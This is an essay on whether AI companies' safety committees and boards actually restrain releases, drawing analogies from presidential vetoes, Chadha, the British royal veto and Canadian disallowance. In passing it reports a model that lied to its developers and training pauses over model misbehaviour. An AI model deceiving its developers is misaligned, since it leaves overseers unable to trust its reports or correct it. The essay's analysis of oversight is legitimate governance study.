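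OpenAI paused training a second time around the end of September, but it is unclear who ordered the pause. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) mentions the pause in its coverage of David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, which left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, giving the committee even more formal power would do little good.

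### Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos

Anthropic's most visible act of restraint has been to limit who can use its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model to find and fix such flaws. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, its published account of the safety tests, that this decision did not stem from any requirement of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so management restricted the model at its own discretion.

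A later release followed a similar pattern. Since November, most customers have been able to use Claude Fable 5.2. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards in those fields. Anthropic has not said that its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust demanded any of these limits.

Restricting a model is also much cheaper than blocking it, since the company can still sell access to selected customers. Anthropic saw no need to go further in August, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing or staggering some releases, "but neither is stopping".

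### Changing the rules before anyone enforces them

A company that expects a safety rule to become inconvenient can rewrite it before anyone has to apply it, as Anthropic did with its best-known promise. In the first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. There is no public record of Anthropic pausing under that policy. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed the commitment. The narrower commitment to delay remains, but it depends partly on what competitors do.

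Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could just as well have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. The difference in 2026 was that its models were much closer to the levels at which the promise might have constrained it.

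Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed this procedure, nobody bypassed the board, and the directors agreed to remove a rule that they might one day have used against management. That makes the change legitimate, but it also suggests that the board did not see protecting the old promise as its job.

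Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards so that the standard no longer required protecting the model against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic presented this as a modest clarification, but Opus 4 was the first model for which it used that level, so it changed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

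OpenAI announced in August that it planned to revise the *Preparedness Framework*, as Astra was approaching the top threshold. The timing raises a similar suspicion, but the stated purpose was to add requirements. The existing framework concentrates on release, and OpenAI wanted a broader one that would also cover monitoring, alignment and security during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and external release. OpenAI also released Astra under the old rules, so it did not need to loosen them first. An earlier revision, from April 2025, is more worrying because it allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

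Rewriting the safety policies would weaken Anthropic's veto holders more than OpenAI's. OpenAI's committee can demand safeguards even for a model that meets the framework's standards, so a looser framework would leave its legal power intact, although the committee would lose a convenient standard to point to. Anthropic's board and trust have only one approval right over models, which comes from the policy's clause on marginal risk and would disappear if Anthropic deleted that clause.

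A company can also weaken a framework without changing its text, by dispersing the people who apply it. The Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI moved staff around but kept the team's name. The answer matters to the committee, which depends on assessments by the company's employees.

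### Who has actually stopped a model?

| Date | Event | Who decided, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India before the safety review | Microsoft; the joint safety board approved afterwards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI postpones its open-weight model | Altman announced it; the committee's role is unknown |
| Before May 2026 | OpenAI delays two unnamed models | The committee requested it; management did not resist |
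| February 2026 | Anthropic removes its broad commitment to pause | Management proposed such changes; the board approved them |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Mythos models | Management |
| June 2026 | OpenAI continues an evaluation despite an alert | On-call staff |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI pauses training, then restarts its largest run | Management; it briefed the committee on new controls |
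| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Management; the committee's role is unknown |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Management; the committee's role is unknown |
| Around the end of September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again | Unknown |

Management at both companies has held back models at some cost, but no veto holder is publicly known to have overruled a management team that wanted to go ahead. The two delays Kolter described come closest, but he said nobody resisted them.

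On a favourable reading, this is how a good veto should work. OpenAI's managers knew that the committee could halt a release and that California could sue if the company ignored the order, so they had good reason to fix problems before the committee raised them and to agree when it asked for more time. Some employees evidently think that the committee matters. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers, they addressed their open letter to the committee first (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

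On an unfavourable reading, management stops and restarts when it wants to. It had plenty of reasons for caution in 2026 that had nothing to do with a committee, including an embarrassing break-in, the risk of lawsuits and a model that lied to its developers. It also chose how long the pauses lasted. In the one confirmed case of a company skipping a safety approval, the veto holder approved afterwards.

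The record shows that safety has interfered with at least some launches at these companies, but it gives much less reason to credit the vetoes. OpenAI could settle part of the question by disclosing which two models the committee asked it to delay and whether management had already decided to wait.

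## How can a veto that is never used still restrain anyone?

An unused veto can restrain a proposer who anticipates how its holder would react, even if the holder has not ordered or threatened anything. The political scientist Carl Friedrich named this the *rule of anticipated reactions* in the 1930s and returned to it in a chapter on influence in *Man and His Government* (1963).

At an AI company, a committee's veto could affect a model months before the committee meets. An engineer might remove the model's ability to work unsupervised overnight because her manager said the committee would never accept it. The committee would then approve a safer model without knowing that its veto had changed anything.

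The rule also gives any idle committee an excuse, because its defenders can say that management secretly fears it, and a lack of vetoes can't prove them wrong. Testing the claim requires looking at what proposers do when they expect a veto. Political scientists have studied this in detail for American presidents, because Congress leaves a public record of how its bills change.

### What does Congress give up to avoid a veto?

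A US president can veto any bill Congress passes, and Congress can usually override the veto with a two-thirds majority in both houses. Charles Cameron, a political scientist at Princeton, studied the 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992. His essay *The Presidential Veto* reports that presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed, but most bills are minor, and presidents nearly always sign those. Under divided government, when the president's opponents control Congress, presidents vetoed as many as 20% of very important bills.

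An overall approval rate could mislead in the same way at an AI company, which may release many small updates for every model whose release is worth debating. A committee that approved 98% of all releases could be a rubber stamp, or it could be refusing one in five of the important ones.

Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) argues that the veto gives presidents a lot of influence over legislation even though they rarely use it. The clearest evidence comes from veto threats. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) examined 443 bills, 106 of which the president had threatened to veto. Congress gave the president everything he asked for on 10 of the threatened bills, something on 63 and nothing on 33. These raw numbers understate the effect of a threat, because the study included every vetoed bill of any importance but only a sample of the signed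 ones. Corrected for this, the figures imply that only about one threat in nine got nothing. More than half of the threatened bills ended with a partial concession and the president's signature.

In this sample, presidents vetoed all 33 of the bills on which Congress conceded nothing after a veto threat, and Congress overrode only six of those vetoes. The presidents' consistency in carrying out their threats helps explain why Congress took them seriously.

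Congress might have dropped some of the offending provisions without a threat. To account for this, *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* compares provisions that drew a veto threat with similar provisions that did not. In bills passed between 1985 and 2016, Congress dropped about half of the threatened provisions, a far greater share than in the comparison group.

Who makes the threat also matters. *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (Stuessy, 2020) found that vetoes followed more often when an official statement said the president intended to veto a bill than when it said advisers would recommend a veto. A warning from a safety committee's chair would probably worry management more than a staff member's guess about what the committee might do.

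But a threat is already a use of the veto, so a committee that never says anything has to rely on proposers anticipating its veto. Cameron calls this "silent tempering" when it happens to legislation, and suspects that it matters even more than open vetoes and threats. He also admits that it is very hard to measure, because every president has had the veto and there is no president without one for comparison. So there is good evidence that explicit threats change proposals when the proposer believes them, but much weaker evidence that a veto changes them just by existing.

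George W. Bush's presidency shows how easily people can misread a record without vetoes. In *The Veto-Free Presidency*, Tenpas (2006) noted that by May 2006 Bush had threatened vetoes 135 times but had not cast one in more than five years in office. His supporters could argue that the threats had been enough. But Bush also signed several bills he had first opposed, including campaign finance reform, to keep his party united, according to Tenpas. One of his advisers said that any veto would come by "mutual agreement" with Republican leaders in Congress. A safety committee would look much the same if it delayed only the models management was willing to delay.

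George W. Bush cast his first veto in July 2006 and eleven more after the Democrats took control of Congress in 2007. He had gone five years without a veto while Congress was friendly, so that record was very little help in predicting how he would treat a hostile one.

### When does it pay to fix a model first?

Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, explain why powerful vetoes can be rare. If Congress knew exactly what the president would accept, it would never pass a bill that he would veto unless it could override him. It would pass the best bill it could get, and the president would sign it. The veto would change the law without anyone using it, so no one could judge the president's power from the number of vetoes.

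In their model, vetoes happen when Congress is unsure what the president will accept and guesses wrong. In one example, the current policy is at 0 on a scale and Congress wants to move it to 1. A tough president would accept a move to 0.5 at most, while a moderate one would accept 1. Congress can offer 0.5 and be sure of getting it, or offer 1 and risk a veto that leaves the policy at 0. It should offer 1 only if it thinks the president is less than 50% likely to be tough.

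An AI company faces a similar choice when its model has a safety problem that management would rather not fix. Suppose that fixing the problem first would delay the release, and that the company would lose d from the delay. If management submits the model as it is and the committee vetoes it, the company still has to fix the model, so it loses d plus a further k, which might include wasted launch preparations, embarrassment and directors' reduced trust in management. Let p be management's estimate of the chance that the committee would veto the model and the veto would hold.

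Submitting the unfixed model costs p × (d + k) on average, while fixing it first costs d. So management should fix the model first when

p ≥ d / (d + k)

If d is 3 and k is 5, the threshold is 3/8, or 0.375. Any unit works, such as millions of dollars, as long as d and k use the same one, because the threshold depends only on their ratio.

A veto succeeds only if the committee learns of the problem, is willing to act on it and gets management to obey. Suppose management puts the chance that the committee learns of the problem at 0.8, the chance that it would then act at 0.6, and the chance that its veto would then hold at 0.9. Multiplying these gives a p of 0.43, which is above the threshold, so management fixes the model and the veto works without being used. Management does this even though it thinks it would probably get away with submitting the model as it is, because a 43% chance of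 losing 8 is worse than losing 3 for certain.

Suppose the committee tries to block another model and fails, and management now believes the next veto has only a 0.5 chance of holding. Then p falls to 0.24, and management submits the unfixed model. The committee has lost its practical force, although its legal powers have not changed.

Competition can have the same effect without any failure by the committee. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a delay might cost 6 instead of 3. That would raise the threshold to 0.55, so the original p of 0.43 would no longer be enough. Even if management were certain to obey, p would reach only 0.48. The committee would also have to become better informed or more willing to act, or the further cost of a veto would have to rise from 5 to about 7.9.

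This result should worry anyone who relies on a veto that worked in calmer times. A committee could deter management for years and then stop deterring it just as a competitor catches up, when management is most tempted to cut corners.

Management can also respond to a feared veto by hiding the problem. With the original costs, the veto no longer restrains management if the committee's chance of learning about the problem drops below about 0.69. Management influences that chance because it decides which tests to run and how to describe the results. A strong veto therefore gives management reason both to make models safer and to tell the committee less. Which it does depends on how hard it is to mislead the committee and what happens to people who get caught.

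These numbers are invented, and no management team calculates its options this neatly. The model also covers only cases where management would otherwise have gone ahead.

### What can anyone learn from a committee that never objects?

In the model, p is what management believes, which may be wrong. If management thinks a determined committee is timid, the committee will deter nobody until it acts. The opposite mistake can let a timid committee restrain management for years. *Decisions and Nondecisions*, a classic paper on power, rejects the idea that a person or group can have power in isolation. A safety veto is a good example, since its practical force depends on what management believes about the people who hold it.

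Management's opinion of the committee will change as it watches what the committee does. Suppose, in a separate example from the one above, that 0.6 is the chance that a new committee is of a kind that ever vetoes anything, and that such a committee would block a doubtful release half the time. Of 100 new committees, 60 would sometimes veto and 40 never would. If each receives a doubtful release, 30 of the 60 block it, while the other 30 and all 40 that never veto let it through. So after a committee lets one doubtful release through, the chance that it is the kind that ever vetoes falls from 0.6 to 30 in 70, or about 0.43.

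A second doubtful release without a veto lowers the chance to 0.27, and a third lowers it to 0.16. A single veto at any point would have raised it to 1.

If the company had submitted only safe models, all 100 committees would have approved them, and the chance would have stayed at 0.6. So approving a hundred harmless updates should not damage a committee's reputation, but approving three doubtful releases in one summer could nearly destroy it.

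Deciding which releases were doubtful is harder than the example suggests. A company that takes its committee seriously will fix many doubtful models before submitting them, so submitting one suggests that management doesn't expect a veto. If the committee then approves the model, both the submission and the approval give observers reason to trust the veto less. GPT-6 Astra might have been such a case, though the committee's part in that release is unknown.

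A secret veto can deter management without the public learning of it. If a committee privately blocks one of three doubtful models, management knows for certain that the committee is willing to use its veto. A member of the public who sees no veto would put the chance of that willingness at only 0.16 if they assumed that every veto becomes public, and at 0.39 if they knew that half stay secret.

A private refusal deters only the people who know about it, however. The chief executive may remember it well while the engineers planning the next model have never heard of it, and a new chief executive might not know either. A committee that wants to influence decisions early in development has to make sure its refusals are known inside the company, even if it keeps them from the press.

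In the updating example, a new veto holder also has a reason to act early. Nolan McCarty, Cameron's co-author, found a similar incentive among presidents. A president who vetoes bills early in his term gains a reputation for toughness that helps him in later negotiations. Congress knows this, so it gives him a kind of honeymoon by sending him more acceptable bills at first. Cameron and McCarty report evidence for this under divided government but not when one party controls both branches. A new safety committee may get similar treatment while management is still unsure what the committee will tolerate, so the absence of vetoes in its first year could be a sign that management respects its power. That explanation becomes less convincing once management has tested the committee with a few doubtful models.

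### The legislative veto after the Supreme Court struck it down

If a veto works mainly through what the proposer expects, it might keep working after it has lost its legal force. This happened to part of the *legislative veto*, a clause in a law that lets Congress, one of its houses or a single committee cancel an executive branch decision without passing a new law. Congress is the veto holder in this case, and the president or an agency is the proposer.

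The legislative veto began when President Herbert Hoover wanted to reorganise the government without pushing every change through Congress. Fisher (1993) recounts in *The Legislative Veto* that Congress gave Hoover this authority in 1932, on condition that either house could reject a reorganisation within 60 days. Over the next half-century, Congress put similar clauses into many other laws. Agencies tolerated these clauses because Congress gave agencies more freedom when it knew it could object later.

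The Supreme Court ended the legal side of this bargain in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha was a foreign student who had overstayed his visa. The immigration authorities suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives used a legislative veto to cancel the suspensions for him and five others on a list of 340. The Court ruled that Congress could change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. By one dissenting justice's count, the decision invalidated nearly 200 other legislative veto clauses.

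Congress kept writing legislative vetoes after the decision. Fisher counted more than 200 new ones in the first decade, and the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) cites a survey that found nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013. These figures show only that Congress kept claiming the power, not that anyone obeyed. The Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005) offers better evidence of compliance, because it describes agencies still asking committees for approval before moving certain funds from one purpose to another.

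Agencies still ask for the committees' approval because Congress sets their funding each year. An agency that ignored a committee's objection would probably win in court, but a few months later it would have to ask Congress for its next budget, and the committee could cut its funds or attach stricter conditions to them. In terms of the model, the Court removed the legal duty to obey but left the penalty for defiance high. Agencies also benefit from cooperating, since a committee that trusts them has less reason to write every detail of their spending into law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) concludes that these committee vetoes "still work".

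*Chadha* did more damage where the executive branch did not need Congress's continuing goodwill. The law that gives presidents emergency economic powers originally let Congress end their use by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. Now Congress has to pass a new law, which the president can veto. Jonathan Zasloff, a law professor, argues in Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* that this left Congress unable to reverse Donald Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs without a two-thirds majority. He thinks Congress would have come under enormous pressure to act if it had still had a legislative veto.

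The Foundation for American Innovation puts less blame on the Court, arguing that Congress had failed to use its veto over emergency powers effectively even before 1983. If so, the Court took away a legal right that already had little practical force. Zasloff himself doubts that restoring the veto would be enough, given how reluctant the Republican Congress has been to confront Trump.

Congressional committees kept their influence over agencies that needed new funding every year, but Congress lost much of its legal hold over a president who could use emergency powers without returning for approval. A safety committee has similar influence if management regularly needs something from it, such as approval for the next model. A chief executive who defies the committee over one release would have to deal with the same people a few months later. But if management can go ahead whenever the committee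 stays silent, it has much less reason to keep the committee happy.

### How could anyone tell a feared veto from a dead one?

A veto that people fear and one that has lost its force can both go unused, but they should leave different evidence inside a company. Most of this evidence also has innocent explanations, which an investigator would have to rule out.

| Evidence | If management fears the veto | If the veto is dead | Other possible explanation |
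|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn proposals | Management drops or reworks some models shortly before the committee's review | Every model on the release plan reaches the committee and passes | The withdrawn models were too expensive or did not work well |
| Launch dates | The schedule leaves time for objections, and dates move after the committee asks questions | Management books the launch before the committee has met | Engineering problems caused the delay |
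| Recorded conditions | The committee approves models on specific conditions and checks that management has met them | The committee approves models without conditions, or asks only for what management has already done | Management and the committee agreed from the start |
| Minutes | Members discuss refusing and ask for evidence that management did not offer | Members hear a presentation and approve it | Lawyers removed the disagreements from the minutes |
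| Internal messages | Staff argue about what the committee would accept | Staff treat the review as a formality | Staff misjudge the committee |

The order of events would often be more informative than any single document. Suppose a company postpones a launch and the minutes show that the committee asked for more tests. If the committee asked on Monday and management moved the date on Thursday, the committee may well have caused the delay. If management had moved the date the week before, the committee was only agreeing with management's decision.

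Withdrawn proposals are the best evidence of anticipated reactions, because they can show management changing course before the committee has said anything. They are also the easiest evidence to miss, because a team that drops an idea in conversation will not write a memo about it. After a few years, staff may avoid certain ideas without remembering why. An investigator who looked only at formal proposals would underestimate a veto that had worked well for a long time.

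The research on veto threats is convincing partly because it compares provisions that a president threatened to veto with similar ones that no president had threatened. Someone with access to an AI company's records could likewise compare models that the committee can stop with similar models that it cannot, such as those the company uses only internally. If management is more careful with the models the committee can stop, and the risks are about the same, the veto is probably part of the reason. If management treats both groups alike, its caution must have another cause, or the committee's influence must extend beyond its formal powers.

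OpenAI would be a natural place to test whether an unused veto restrains anyone, because its safety committee has clearer power over releases than over internal testing. A comparison of the two would have to allow for the extra risks of testing dangerous abilities. It would also need records of many decisions, including uneventful ones, which only the company has.

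## When does long disuse end a power?

A veto lapses through disuse (desuetude) when people come to think it would be illegitimate for its holder to use it, even if the documents still grant the right. The length of the disuse usually matters less than whether the holder had good occasions to use the veto, knowingly let them pass, and did so for a reason that would apply again.

### What turns a habit into a rule?

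The Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey distinguished the laws of a constitution from its conventions. Whittington (2013), in *The Status of Unwritten Constitutional Conventions in the United States*, writes that Dicey saw conventions as a "constitutional morality" that limits officials' discretion. On this view, no amount of disuse repeals a legal power. The British monarch could still refuse a bill without breaking any law, but would break a convention. Vermeule (2013), in *Conventions in Court*, explains that Commonwealth lawyers sometimes call such an act "legal but unconstitutional".

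Dicey sometimes argued that anyone who broke a convention would sooner or later have to break a law too. Vermeule finds no convincing general reason to believe this, and it seems wrong for a veto. If a monarch refused a bill, the government might resign and nobody else might be able to form a new one, but that punishment would be political, not legal.

A convention also has to be more than a habit. The US president pardons a turkey every Thanksgiving, and Vermeule points out that no sensible person would be outraged if a president stopped. To tell the two apart, Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, proposed asking what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule.

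The second question is usually the most useful one for judging an unused veto. A safety committee that approves every model because every model seems safe has only formed a habit. But if it approves a model it considers dangerous because its members think the decision belongs to the chief executive, it has started to follow a rule against using its veto.

Vermeule rejects the third question, arguing that people need rules partly because they disagree about the reasons for them. At an AI company, for example, management might think a safety committee should only advise, while the committee might think the opposite. The question still helps predict whether a practice will last, because a practice that nobody can justify is easier to abandon. The second question is hard for outsiders to answer, because an official who merely fears punishment will often claim to be acting on principle.

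### How a power can die while its text survives

In *Constitutional Amendment by Constitutional Desuetude* (2014), the constitutional scholar Richard Albert set out the best-known theory of how constitutional powers lapse through disuse. He argues that a written power falls into desuetude if officials consciously leave it unused for a long time and publicly repudiate it. An unwritten rule against using the power then replaces the written one. Albert's *Los métodos de la reforma informal* (2019) distinguishes desuetude from dormancy, the condition of a power designed for rare use, such as the Australian governor-general's power to dismiss a government.

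Dicey also accepted that a power could lie dormant. Katz writes in *Why Write?* that Dicey compared the American power to amend the constitution to "a monarch who slumbers and sleeps". Only the Civil War had roused it to serious action in ninety years, but Dicey did not conclude that the power had ended.

Vermeule's earlier article, *The Atrophy of Constitutional Powers* (2012), puts more weight on public belief. When a power goes unused for a long time, people come to see its absence from political life as part of how the system works. An official who then uses it looks like a usurper, even if the constitutional text has never changed. This could happen without anyone repudiating the power, because the people who remember its use retire or die.

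A veto holder worried about disuse has a different remedy under each of the two theories. If a power ends only when its holder repudiates it, the holder can keep the veto by refusing to disown it. If public belief that the power has lapsed is enough to end it, the holder may have to use the veto occasionally, or at least remind people that it might.

### The British royal veto after 1708

The last refusal of royal assent, in March 1708, is a poor precedent for a royal veto because Queen Anne was following her ministers' advice. Both houses of Parliament had passed a bill to arm a militia in Scotland. News then arrived that a French fleet was carrying James Stuart, the Catholic claimant to the throne, towards the Scottish coast. Ministers feared that the militia might join him and advised Anne to refuse the bill. William III's refusals in the 1690s are better examples of a monarch resisting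 Parliament.

The royal veto kept some practical force long after it was last used in 1708. In 1801, the prime minister, William Pitt, wanted to let Catholics sit in Parliament. George III believed that agreeing would break his coronation oath and made his opposition plain, so Pitt resigned without introducing a bill. The King's influence over who became a minister also helped him, but judging his power only by the 93 years since the last refusal would have underestimated it.

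The hardest test came over Home Rule, the plan to give Ireland its own parliament. The House of Lords had lost its absolute veto over most bills in 1911 and could only delay them, so by 1914 it could no longer stop the Home Rule bill. Unionists in Ulster were arming to resist it. Leading Conservatives told George V that he could refuse his assent or replace his ministers. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, replied that monarchs had followed their ministers' advice for two hundred years, and that abandoning the practice would drag the Crown into party politics.

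George V did not accept that the power to refuse royal assent was gone. He feared that either signing or refusing the Irish Home Rule bill would alienate half his subjects. In July 1914 he brought the party leaders to Buckingham Palace to look for a compromise, but they found none. A letter drafted for him at the end of that month treated refusal as still possible, but only with convincing evidence that it would avert a national disaster. Britain entered the First World War days later. In September he signed the bill, and Parliament suspended its operation.

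By Jennings's test, two centuries of precedents and a strong democratic reason both counted against a veto in 1914. But the King was less sure than Asquith that he was bound, so disuse had not quite ended the power. His decision to sign probably did more to end it than the previous century of routine assents. After he had signed a bill that threatened civil war, his successors would struggle to justify vetoing a milder one.

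Ministers might still be able to rely on the precedent of 1708. In 2019, when Parliament was passing Brexit laws against the government's wishes, some lawyers argued that ministers could advise Elizabeth II to refuse assent. This would have given the government a veto over Parliament through the Queen's legal power. Ministers gave no such advice, and she approved the laws.

### Canada's power to strike down provincial laws

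Canada's power of disallowance is a better test of Albert's theory, because it is written into the constitution and federal governments used it often. It lets the federal cabinet annul a provincial law within one year of receiving it. According to Albert's count in Dalwood (2024), in *Original Powers*, the cabinet did this 112 times: 65 between 1867 and 1896, 31 from then until 1920, and 16 from 1920 to 1943.

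Canada's federal government returned to disallowing provincial laws in 1937, after the power might easily have looked dead. By 1936 no federal government had used it for about a decade, and the justice minister, Ernest Lapointe, had said he did not think Ottawa could easily use it. The next year, Alberta's Social Credit government passed laws to control the banks, and Ottawa disallowed three of them. By 1943 it had disallowed eleven Alberta laws.

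Lapointe's cabinet also asked the Supreme Court whether the power still existed. In 1938 the judges unanimously ruled that it did, and that the only limits on it were those in the constitution's text. Justice Albert Hudson saw "no room for serious argument" on the point. The cabinet had used the power shortly before the ruling, so the judges were not reviving a forgotten power.

After 1943, federal governments had further chances to use disallowance but declined. In 1977, Pierre Trudeau, then prime minister, came under pressure to disallow Quebec's Charter of the French Language, which banned English on commercial signs. He thought disallowance would cause more political harm than letting the courts settle the dispute. But he still considered the power suitable for laws that clearly invaded federal authority or caused disorder beyond the province.

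In 1981 the Supreme Court remarked that disallowance, "although in law still open", had "to all intents and purposes, fallen into disuse". The ruling, on the federal government's plan to change the constitution without most provinces' consent, also adopted Jennings's three questions. The judges were describing how the power was used in practice. They did not overturn the 1938 decision, and the power kept its legal force.

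Albert goes further and calls the power unusable. In his view, Canadians now see the provinces as partners of the federal government rather than its subordinates, and Ottawa sends disputed questions to the Supreme Court instead. He notes that by 1990, 84% of such references had concerned federalism. He also says the related power of reservation was last used in 1937, but it was used again in 1961, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that old powers have lapsed.

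Dalwood disputes the verdict on disallowance, arguing that politicians never repudiated the power as clearly as Albert's theory requires. Trudeau offered in 1971 to give it up in return for a charter of rights, but he withdrew the offer when the provinces insisted on a *notwithstanding clause*, which lets a legislature override some of those rights. In her reading, the power survived as a check on that clause. In April 2024, she called on Ottawa to disallow provincial laws restricting the rights of transgender people where a province had invoked the clause.

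Her history is good evidence against the claim that everyone had abandoned disallowance in 1982, but weaker evidence that a government would use the power today. Federal governments offered again to remove it in the failed constitutional negotiations of 1987 and 1992, and a government can keep a power to bargain with even if it never plans to use it. When Saskatchewan invoked the notwithstanding clause in 2023 for a law on pupils' names and pronouns, Ottawa let the one-year deadline for disallowing the law pass. In September 2025, Ottawa asked the Supreme Court to limit how provinces use the clause, which fits Albert's view that the courts have taken over the role of disallowance.

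Canada's notwithstanding clause shows the risk of concluding that disuse has ended a power. *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause* (Albert, 2018) discussed both the clause's decline and how to revive it. Within a few years, provinces were using the clause in some of the country's most heated disputes.

### Can practice change a written rule?

Albert calls desuetude a form of informal amendment, and American scholars disagree about whether informal amendment is legitimate. In *Constitution by Convention*, Issacharoff and Morrison (2020) argue that long-settled arrangements between the branches of government should have presumptive legal force. In their view, courts should usually accept actions that fit an established practice and look harder at departures from it. But they don't want every custom to become law, and they warn against treating past practice as rigidly binding.

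Prakash (2020), in *Against Constitution by Convention*, replies that officials do not end a power by declining to use it. Presidents may go years without vetoing a bill, but they cannot give the veto away, because powers do not belong to "the transients in federal offices". His example is a clause in the Fourteenth Amendment that cuts a state's seats in Congress if it denies eligible citizens the vote. Congress has consistently ignored this clause, but he considers it still binding.

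The old limit on presidential terms supports him. Presidents had long followed George Washington's example of serving no more than two terms, and some people came to think the Constitution required it. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 anyway. His opponents needed a formal amendment, ratified in 1951, to make the limit binding.

Prakash also doubts that silence means consent. Senators may say nothing about a president's war because they would rather not be on record for or against it. He adds that a constitution made by practice favours the president, who can act faster than Congress and so sets more of the practice. At an AI company, the chief executive would have that advantage, because management makes decisions about models every day while a safety committee meets occasionally. A rule that practice makes law would therefore gradually transfer power to management.

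Prakash has the better argument about the legal force of unused vetoes, though Issacharoff and Morrison's presumption better describes the practical problem. The first veto after a long gap may be valid, but its holder will have to explain why this case is different from all the earlier ones that were not vetoed.

### Which missed occasions count?

A power may go unused because it was never needed. *Constitutional Job Placement* (2014) makes this point about rules that courts have never enforced, which may lack an enforcement record because hardly anyone breaks them. If there has been no occasion for a veto in years, its disuse is little evidence of whether the holder has given it up, just as a committee's approval of safe models is little evidence of whether it would refuse dangerous ones.

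Failure to use a power is evidence that it has lapsed only if the holder knew the facts, knew it could act and faced the kind of case the power was meant for. The reason for declining also matters. George V doubted that a veto would help, which left open the use of a veto in a case where it might. Trudeau preferred to rely on the courts but identified a class of laws for which disallowance would still be proper. Decisions like these narrow a power before they end it, so it may survive for extreme cases long after people have ruled it out for ordinary ones.

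By this test, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is far from losing its power through disuse. The power is only a few years old, and the company reaffirmed it in 2025. The committee may have knowingly chosen not to use it when GPT-6 Astra was released, but the reason for that choice would matter more than the choice itself. Members were doing their job if they read the test results and judged the safeguards adequate. But if they had serious doubts and held back because they felt that a committee should not stop a flagship product, they took a first step towards losing the power. The public does not know which happened.

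### Can a company's veto lapse in law?

Company law has no general rule that a power expires through disuse. Companies also need such a rule less than countries do, because they can often remove an unwanted veto within hours. Canada, by contrast, still has disallowance partly because several attempts to rewrite its constitution failed.

How easily a company can remove a safety veto depends on where the veto is written. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee of directors. A veto that rests only on a board resolution is the easiest to remove. A veto in the bylaws, the company's internal rules, is somewhat safer. Stockholders can amend the bylaws, and so can the full board if the charter allows it, but a committee cannot amend them to protect itself. Changing the charter, the company's founding document, normally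 requires both a board decision and a stockholder vote.

A veto can also be written into a contract, which usually can't be changed unless both sides agree. Since 2024, Delaware's statute has expressly allowed a company to promise its stockholders that it will not take certain actions without the approval of a named person or body. The OpenAI Foundation owns shares in the company beneath it, so this rule could support the approval right that the Foundation promised its committee. It would not solve the problem of the two overlapping boards.

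*Waiver* and *acquiescence* come closer to desuetude. Someone waives a right by intentionally giving it up while knowing they have it. Someone acquiesces when they know the facts but stay quiet or cooperate for so long that others reasonably think they have accepted what happened. Both usually affect a particular decision and leave the right available next time.

Eldon Klaassen founded the software company Allegro and was its chief executive until November 2012, when the other directors removed him without warning. He helped his successor settle in, discussed a consulting role and waited about seven months before suing. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that he had acquiesced and could no longer undo the dismissal. It did not rule that directors could remove later chief executives without warning. A safety committee that knowingly let one release pass would likewise lose its chance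 to block that release, but not its power over the next one.

Contracts often include a clause stating that a failure or delay in using a right does not waive it. Such a clause makes it much harder for management to argue that years of silence ended a veto. But it is not a complete defence, because the parties can also change a contract by their conduct. In a 1972 dispute between Pepsico and one of its bottlers, the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that conduct could modify a written agreement even if the agreement required changes to be in writing. OpenAI's contract with the Foundation is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it has such a clause.

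Delaware's Court of Chancery came closest to recognising desuetude, the loss of a rule's force through disuse, in *In re Ivey & Ellington* (1945). It accepted that a company could change its bylaws without a formal vote by following a definite and uniform practice that contradicted them. The practice had to last long enough for a judge to infer that the stockholders knew about it and agreed. The standard is demanding, and leaving a power unused does not contradict the rule that grants it.

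Under this standard, a hundred releases without an objection are consistent with an objection rule, but every release without the committee's approval breaks an approval rule. If the committee knows about these releases and never complains, management can argue that everyone has agreed to drop the requirement. An approval rule is therefore stronger when people follow it but easier to lose when they don't. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which the joint safety board approved only afterwards, would by itself be weak evidence of a practice of skipping approval, but several similar episodes would be stronger evidence.

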